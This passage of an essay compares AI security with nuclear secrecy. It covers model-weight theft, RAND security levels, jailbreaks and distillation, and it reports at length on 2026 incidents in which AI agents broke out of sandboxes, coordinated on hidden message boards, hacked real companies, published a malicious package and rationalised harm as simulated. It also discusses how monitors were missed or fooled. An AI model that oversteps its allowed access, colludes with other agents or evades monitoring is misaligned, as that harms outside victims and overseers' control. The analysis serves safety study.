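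The investigators admitted that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". The Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks wanted attention, but a state that steals software to use it has good reason to hide the theft. The known cases therefore probably understate how often such thefts succeed.

The investigators thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the CIA's folder of finished tools. That folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to export.

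### What an AI company has to protect

The weights of a leading AI model also run to terabytes. The time needed to copy them is simply

time = size of the weights / rate at which data can leave

Copying two terabytes of weights would take 33 minutes at a gigabyte a second, but more than six years at 10 kilobytes a second. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought that limiting the rate would be extremely useful, while others said it would not work and would badly hamper legitimate use. Part of the difficulty is that a popular service answering a billion requests a day with three kilobytes of text each would send out three terabytes a day, more than the size of the model. A limit would therefore have to apply separately to each machine that holds the weights.

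Weights are attractive to thieves because they hold the result of expensive training. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model is cheap by comparison. At the prices RAND quoted in 2024, $1,000 would have bought about 150 million words of output. A thief with the weights can also run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring, and no patch can disable the copy. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

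Research methods are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that some of the most valuable ideas in AI fit into a short conversation, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Methods are also spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, so a company cannot lock them all in one place. The study recommends compartmentalization as the central safeguard. At the higher levels of protection, this would mean restricting researchers' travel and communication, much as Groves did.

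A stolen method is worth less at first than stolen weights, because the thief still has to train a model, but it may be worth more in the long run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that had learned this technique before it was published could have improved every model it trained afterwards.

Many more people need access to a running model than to its weights, because customers pay to use it. Users can misuse the model or jailbreak it, which means finding wording that gets round its safeguards. But the owner can cut off a user's access at any time.

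| What gets out | What the recipient gains | What the recipient still needs | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The finished model, without restrictions or monitoring | Chips to run it | No |
| Research methods | Better models now and in later generations | Chips, data and skilled staff | No, though methods go out of date |
| Access to a running model | Use of the model, and answers to learn from | Very little | Yes, except for answers already given |

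### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND gave companies and governments a common scale for the security of weights. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to military attack. They then defined each level by the attackers it should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
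| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary good practice, such as controls on who can open sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff computers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
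| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those serving users; eight layers |

RAND stated in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts agreed closely about the lowest two levels but much less about the highest. A few thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a major state's best operation. They also disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with direct access to the weights to the low tens, which some considered unnecessary or unworkable.

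RAND intended its lists of measures as a guide and warned against treating them as a complete standard. The CIA's experience supports the warning, since its network had passed every check. Counting layers can also mislead. Eight layers are much stronger than two if an attacker must defeat each one separately, but one administrator with wide permissions may be able to switch off several at once.

The leading AI companies do not publish enough for outsiders to place them on this scale with confidence. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, could only estimate the companies' levels because they were not public. The speaker also said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. Any company that allows this falls short of SL2.

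Other evidence suggests that companies have reached the middle of the scale at best. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* recounts that Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, when it could no longer make a strong case that the relevant risk from its newest model was low. The company aimed those measures at criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not at sophisticated insiders or governments that target it specifically, which puts them a little below SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have their own scale, and think most leading developers may already take the basic precautions that its two lowest levels require for protecting research methods.

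SL5 still seems to be a goal. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, an attempt to turn RAND's description into detailed requirements for data centres, appeared only in 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, has published a proposal for a national "sprint" to reach it. I would put the leading companies at around SL2 or SL3 in 2026, but a company's security could be better or worse than its public record suggests.

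### Claude Mythos and the difficulty of limiting access

In spring 2026 Anthropic tried to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair as many flaws as possible before attackers had a similar model.

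Anthropic first lost control of the announcement. In late March, outside researchers found nearly 3,000 of its unpublished files at public web addresses, including a draft blog post about the model. The company's publishing system made files public by default, and someone had forgotten to change the setting. Anthropic brought its announcement forward to 7 April.

That day it offered the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. More than 99 percent of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched. By late April, Mozilla had used the model to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

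Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was from information about Anthropic's habits that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a training company. They still had access when the story appeared, but had apparently not used the model for attacks. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

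David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. A simple calculation supports him. If each of 2,000 people independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 86 percent. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model. He gave no evidence for this, although the CIA's experience suggests that a quiet theft by a state might leave none.

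Nobody has reported that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still shut the group out. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) reports that a separate lapse that spring left nearly 2,000 files of the company's source code open to the public for about three hours. Anthropic could end the exposure but could not retrieve any copies people had made.

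On 9 June Anthropic released two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards meant to block misuse for hacking. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Officials had reportedly found ways round the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

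Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic argued that the order was disproportionate. It said that in a demonstration it had seen, the jailbreak led Fable 5 to a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. If that is right, the order protected very little. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in making this argument, but the government gave the company no details of its concern, so outsiders cannot judge the government's case. Anthropic also conceded that no company can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. A government that demanded complete resistance would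 have to keep every leading model off the market.

The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that on 26 June officials allowed some "trusted" American firms to use Mythos. Both models returned on 1 July, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026), which notes that the Commerce Department never explained the controls. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality.

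The order showed that a company can withdraw access to a running model within hours. But if anyone had copied the Mythos weights in April, no order in June could have cut off access to that copy.

Commercial pressure later pushed AI companies towards both tighter and looser safeguards. In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cyber abilities, and OpenAI initially limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers. The same week, Anthropic released new versions of its models that would interrupt some users' security work about 60 percent less often, because customers had complained about refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

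### Ways round a locked vault

Even if the weights were perfectly protected, rivals would still have several ways to catch up. One is distillation, training a new model on an existing model's answers. It copies the behaviour without touching the weights, and anyone who can use the model can attempt it. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly in this way. Researchers have also recovered parts of one of OpenAI's models by sending it queries.

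Sella Nevo of RAND contrasted this with cryptography, where engineers know from decades of testing that they can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it. Nobody has comparable assurance for a model that answers questions on the internet. A company can limit how many questions each customer asks, but a rival can open many accounts.

Rivals can also hire people who know the methods. Researchers change employers often, and California, where several of the leading companies are based, does not enforce agreements not to join a competitor. A company can still sue a former employee who takes documents, but it can do little about what former employees remember, such as which experiments failed.

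Rivals will often make the same discovery themselves. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, OpenAI was reportedly about six months from a model with similar hacking abilities. OpenAI's announcement about Astra came five months later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some methods give their discoverers an advantage for only a few weeks, while others may remain valuable for years.

Developing a model independently is still expensive. DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million for training its V3 model covered only the final run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an outside estimate of about $1.6 billion for the company's servers. A small criminal group could not afford that, but it could wait for an open-weight model, whose maker publishes the weights for anyone to download. In late 2026 the best of these were Chinese and some months behind the best closed models.

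### How much time perfect weight security would buy

These alternatives put a limit on what a perfect vault could achieve. Suppose that, without stealing anything, a rival would match a new model g months after its completion, and that with ordinary security the rival would steal the weights after d months. Then

time gained by perfect weight security = g − d

If d is larger than g, the theft comes too late and the gain is zero. Nobody knows d for any leading model, and g depends on the rival. The reported gap between Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that g is about six months for a strong competitor. For a group that can only download other people's models, g is the time open-weight models take to catch up.

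A gap in months gives a rough measure of the difference in capability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better methods have tripled the value of a given amount of computing power each year, while developers have increased the computing power used for the largest models about fivefold each year. Together these multiply "effective compute" by about 15 a year, so a gap of g months corresponds to a factor of 15^(g/12).

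| Gap without theft | Gain if theft would be immediate | Gain if theft would take three months | Size of the gap in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | None | 2 times |
| 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 4 times |
| 12 months | 12 months | 9 months | 15 times |

Perfect weight security would probably delay a capable competitor by at most six months per model. That is less than half of the roughly 14 months that containment may have gained the United States after 1945. But the delay would recur with each new model, keeping the rival up to six months behind the leader. Without that security, a rival that could steal every new model would stay close behind indefinitely.

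The estimate assumes that the other routes stay as they are. Even if a company guards its weights well, g shrinks if its methods leak or a rival distils its public models, because the rival's own models improve. A company that has reached SL4 for weights may therefore gain more from protecting its methods, or from watching for customers who collect answers in bulk, than from moving to SL5. If progress speeds up, the calculation changes because a six-month gap would then mean a larger difference in ability.

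The value of six months also depends on how people use them. For a model like Mythos, that is the time available to repair thousands of flaws before an attacker can find them with a similar tool. After the flaws are found and corrected, the patches still have to be installed. In 2017 Microsoft had its patch ready almost two months before WannaCry, but the hospitals that suffered were running computers without it.

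## Containing AI systems that act, and whether the weapons precedent applies

Even perfect weight security, which would prevent the theft of an AI model, would not stop the model from breaking into other people's computers. Companies now run their models as agents, which work towards a goal over many steps, running programs and using the results to choose what to do next. Bombs and pathogens do not plan, and the gas at Baneberry escaped through a fault that happened to be there; in sounder rock it would have stayed underground. An agent that meets a barrier can try another way, and if its training rewarded finishing tasks, it may treat the barrier as just another problem to solve.

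The closest precedent is therefore the insider, such as Klaus Fuchs, who also made plans and stopped meeting his contacts when it suited him. Unlike MI5 with Fuchs, an AI company can read much of the reasoning that an agent writes down as it works, and can restart the agent from an earlier point with different information to see what it would do. A company may also run thousands of copies at once. Copies of one model tend to share its faults, so using one to check another gives less protection than asking two people to approve a task.

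### Four companies' models reach real targets

To find out how useful a model would be to a hacker, companies have it attack dummy targets inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to cut a program off from outside systems. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, testers hide secret text on a machine and the model has to break in and find it. The testers switch off the safeguards in customers' versions to measure what the model can do without them. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google left such exercises and entered real organisations' systems.

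OpenAI had sealed its sandbox except for one internal service, which models used to install software. From May, agents exploited flaws in that service, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They used it to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to be working separately. One team noticed some of this in late May. When the agents' activity crashed the service in early July, the staff who responded did not realise what the messages meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests.

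Within days the agents had a new message board. They were working on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym, and some looked for the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and took some private data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, 54 days after an agent had first reached the internet.

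OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they worked at the company for six days. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that they found about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

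Most of the agents already had the text they needed. They carried on because they had read that ExploitGym also checked how a solver had found the text. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what Anthropic found within a day or so. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open, so no model had needed to break out. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access.

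One model, Opus 4.7, could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, downloading user data and deleting records. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the system was real. A third model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the attacks.

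In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a batch that its search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Meta and Google also used Irregular. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by the contractor for giving its Muse Spark model internet access, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). The company told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. Google's Gemini guessed passwords and entered three websites that it had taken to be part of the exercise, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Kerns (2026) adds in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that it reportedly took no information.

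| Developer | How the model reached the internet | How the public learned | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exploited unknown flaws in a permitted service | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | Misaligned models, missed warnings, and monitors that were not running |
| Anthropic | Open connection | Its own reports, 30 July and 9 September | At first an operational failure; later also faults in the models |
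| Meta | Open connection | Its own statement, 5 August | Contractor's misconfiguration |
| Google | Open connection | *Wall Street Journal* report, 18 September | Model thought the sites were part of the test |

Gemini's hacks took place in May, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticised Google for keeping quiet about them for months. Other companies' disclosures in July and August had given Google obvious opportunities to disclose the hacks.

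The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says the agents took sustained, unapproved action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 instances in 122 attempts, according to figures Willison quotes, and knew of no resulting harm. Internet access alone therefore does not explain the agents' behaviour.

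### Misreading the evidence

Anthropic's first report described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and the company took this as evidence that they believed it. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

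The strongest evidence concerned Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Researchers also restarted the original run with stronger clues that the model was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

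Anthropic called this "biased reasoning". It also described the models' willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task as "recklessness". Opus 4.7 was reckless but showed little biased reasoning. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

These experiments are better evidence than the models' own explanations, but they do not show where the faults came from. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single cause. It also tested one possible contributor by training a model on 80 exercises that it could pass by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that this model broke out of simulated sandboxes and attacked simulated companies, while the same model before that training did not go nearly as far.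 Rewarding a model for cheating can evidently produce this kind of behaviour, but the test does not prove that it caused the summer's incidents.

Impossible tasks contributed too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22 percent) of the 898 ExploitGym problems, but these made up 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. At Anthropic, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every exercise can be solved. It also wants models to be told "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because a model that discovers it does have access still hasn't been told whether it may use it.

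The risk of an incident also grows with the number of runs. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If runs were independent and each carried that risk, the chance of at least one harmful run would be 35 percent in 10,000 runs and nearly 99 percent in 100,000. The actual runs were not independent, because four of the six were attempts at the same exercise, and the rate would change in a different setting. But companies that repeat a test thousands of times should plan for behaviour they have never seen in a trial of a hundred runs.

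### Monitors and pauses

OpenAI had software for reading its models' written reasoning and flagging danger, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, though it had improved that version using what it learned from the incident. Anthropic's new live monitors also reliably caught its own incidents when the company tested them on the old records. However, a separate monitor that reviews reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's argument that the model was in a simulation.

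Other agents could be just as persuasive. One OpenAI agent wrote that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and stopped. Another posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission. Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but the attack continued.

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the sandbox configuration. It paused some tests and riskier training for weeks, and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also paused training on models it planned to release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and one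 of the outside investigators, writing a personal view for Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last such warning.

### Can anyone prove that a program is safe?

Better sandboxes might contain today's models, but some computer scientists have argued that nothing could contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far cleverer than any person. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases the argument on a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

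Turing considered whether a program could always determine correctly whether any given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. No such checker can exist. If one did, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever and runs forever otherwise. The checker would be wrong about that program.

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a different checker, Harm(R, D), which always reports correctly whether program R, given data D, will harm people. They then take any program T with any input I and build a new program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

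1. Run T on I, in isolation, where it can hurt nobody.
2. When T stops, do something harmful.

HaltHarm hurts people if T stops, and never reaches the harmful step if T runs forever. Therefore

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T stops on input I

Alfonseca and colleagues define containing a superintelligence as stopping it whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. They assume that it can run any program a computer can run and that at least one harmful action is open to it. A procedure that could contain every such machine would need a perfect harm checker, which would solve Turing's halting problem. Since that is impossible, no single procedure can contain every possible machine.

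The proof is sound, but it rules out only a single checker that works for every program. It is still possible to prove things about a particular program. For example, a program that prints a word and ends will clearly stop. Engineers already prove important properties of restricted kinds of software, including some used for scheduling trains. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a superintelligence would be too general, and its surroundings too complicated, for such methods to help. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from the theorem.

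A developer who accepts some false alarms could also use a checker that sorts programs into "safe", "harmful" and "don't know", and run only the first group. This does not contradict Turing's result, because the checker no longer has to decide every case. It would reject some harmless programs, possibly including every useful one. A sandbox with no outside connections requires no prediction, because it blocks harmless and harmful actions alike. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that complete isolation is possible in principle, but only by giving up the machine's benefits.

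Turing's theorem is also limited because it assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A real computer that receives no new input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so in principle someone could wait to see which happens. This is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

The proof does not depend on a system being intelligent, so it applies as much to ordinary software as to a superintelligence. People run ordinary software safely enough without a perfect checker. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the error rate can at best be made very small, but never zero. Weapons programmes never achieved a zero error rate either. The 2026 escapes came from open connections, flawed software and monitors that nobody had switched on, not from any mathematical limit.

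### What the nuclear comparison covers

Hatz sorted the 43 works in the review into four groups: the early history of the bomb, international security, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety rules. Writers who compare AI with nuclear technology point out that both have peaceful and military uses, could harm whole societies and attract rivalry between great powers. Several also look for AI's equivalent of uranium, a physical input that governments could control, and most often choose advanced chips.

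Critics reply that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that software is harder for inspectors to detect than a reactor, that private companies do much of the research and that experts disagree about the danger. AI's development is also fast and hard to forecast. Some of these contrasts are weaker when AI is compared with nuclear technology in 1945 rather than today. US officials did not foresee when the Soviet Union would have its first bomb, and Groves's staff relied heavily on private firms. The difference in use is harder to dismiss, because a government could keep plutonium away from nearly everyone without depriving them of a tool for their work.

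Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It gives writers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, provides examples of policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss seriously. Researchers learn something even when they find that a nuclear policy would not suit AI. This is a persuasive defence of studying the history but a weaker defence of the proposals, because a plan copied from nuclear policy does need the relevant conditions to be similar. The review included only works that drew lessons from a nuclear case, so it cannot show how many researchers considered the comparison and found it useless.

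### Four responses

Some people want a central project with the security of a weapons programme. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan-style effort to build AI as capable as people. The 2026 escapes strengthen the case for putting one authority in charge of dangerous tests. Anthropic, Meta and Google all had trouble with exercises from the same contractor, and each dealt with it separately. A single authority could have set one standard for sandboxes, required live monitoring and stopped every test when the first problem appeared. It could also call on intelligence agencies to help protect model weights. Los Alamos shows that such a project would not have to compartmentalize its researchers as strictly as Groves wanted.

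A single project would also end the race between domestic companies, which may matter for safety. In work that Hatz reviews, Stafford and colleagues modelled technology races and found them particularly dangerous when competitors were closely matched. But a national project might make the race with other countries worse. Boudreaux and colleagues warn that rivals will see a plan as unfair if it locks in one nation's lead, as the Baruch Plan seemed to do.

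Supporters of openness and independent review can point to how the escapes came to light. Hugging Face published what it knew, OpenAI traced the attack to its own models, and OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its records. Anthropic then found the January incident while preparing those records for METR. If the first two companies had settled the matter privately, Anthropic might not have searched. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in a statement published by OpenAI (2026) that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company's business depends on sharing models, but these events support his claim.

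Developers can be open about accidents without disclosing everything. OpenAI and Anthropic left out details that would have exposed the victims or helped attackers. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives METR's investigators access to confidential records and lets employees speak freely to them, much as outside specialists on the Nevada containment panel examined secret test plans. A central project could adopt the same arrangement if the reviewers could publish their conclusions and the project could not dismiss reviewers for unwelcome findings. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is different because nobody could recall them afterwards.

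Others would not build a system that nobody can contain. Engineers in Nevada could bury a bomb deep enough for the largest yield its materials could produce. Nobody can calculate the full capability of a new AI model in advance, so developers have to test it, and the 2026 accidents happened during such tests. The uncomputability proof shows that no general checker will remove this difficulty. Arnold Wedum faced a simpler version of the problem at Fort Detrick, where he refused to allow new operations until the proper cabinets were in place.

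OpenAI and Anthropic accept part of this argument. OpenAI held back its largest training run while it gathered evidence of safety, and Anthropic said that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for companies to slow down together. Neither has stopped developing more capable models. Under a stricter rule, someone would have to decide what counts as contained, and Tegmark's Compton constant, the estimated chance of losing control, is not yet reliable enough for that decision. A company that stopped alone might let a less careful one take the lead, so the rule would probably have to be a treaty.

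The main argument for dropping the nuclear analogy is that it directs attention to the wrong remedies. After the escapes, companies isolated networks, blocked outgoing traffic, wrote clearer instructions and improved their monitors. Those measures come from computer security and AI research, and devising them required no knowledge of Los Alamos. Hatz notes that the EU's AI Act draws on product safety law, which suits a technology with thousands of ordinary uses. Talk of a new Manhattan Project may also encourage governments to race for a decisive weapon, when most of AI's value and many of its harms will be civilian. Still, an agent breaking into a hospital's computers would not be an ordinary product defect, and product safety law does little to address espionage or rival states.

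### Where they disagree

| Response | What it depends on | Evidence that should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Central, secret project | Secrecy and security keep rivals well behind | Rivals matching each advance within a few months without stealing it |
| Openness and independent review | Outsiders find dangers that insiders miss, and gain little that helps attackers | Reviews that repeatedly add nothing, or attacks that copy published reports |
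| Not building | Barriers fail as models improve, and rivals can be persuaded to stop too | Barriers that hold against much stronger models, or no workable way to verify a halt |
| Dropping the analogy | Nuclear history misleads more than it helps | Policies drawn from it that work for AI, such as controls on chips |

The dispute over rivals depends on how long a lead lasts. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities of the models that attacked Hugging Face. If it is right, a secret project would gain a few months per advance, and a company that refused to build would delay the danger by about as long. Researchers could measure the lead by giving each new open-weight model the same hacking tests as the previous year's closed models and recording how long the open models take to catch up. If that delay grew after governments restricted chips,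 it would be evidence for controlling hardware rather than ideas.

The evidence from Oak Ridge in 1944 and from OpenAI between May and July 2026 counts against secrecy. In both cases, people who lacked information failed to recognise a danger in front of them, whether it was uranium in water or an agent's messages on a software server. But OpenAI's early warning got lost among colleagues who were free to talk to one another, so openness to outsiders would not by itself have fixed that. Anthropic's incidents provide a fairer test of outside review, because the company published its own assessment before METR had completed an independent investigation of the same records. If METR finds serious problems that Anthropic missed, the case for outside review will be stronger. If it finds none, a central project with good internal checkers will look more reasonable.

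The incidents provide less evidence about barriers than their number suggests. Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models went through connections that someone had left open, so their behaviour is almost no evidence of whether a closed sandbox would have held. OpenAI's agents did defeat a sandbox, but it contained a service that could reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another OpenAI model that escaped a sandbox that summer and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

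Developers could learn more by asking each new model to escape from a sandbox inside a second, disconnected one, as Anthropic now asks its testing partners to do. If stronger models kept failing to get past the same barrier, confidence in it should rise. If each generation escaped faster, the argument for not building such models would be hard to rebut. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In Anthropic's simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, and only after writing, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.
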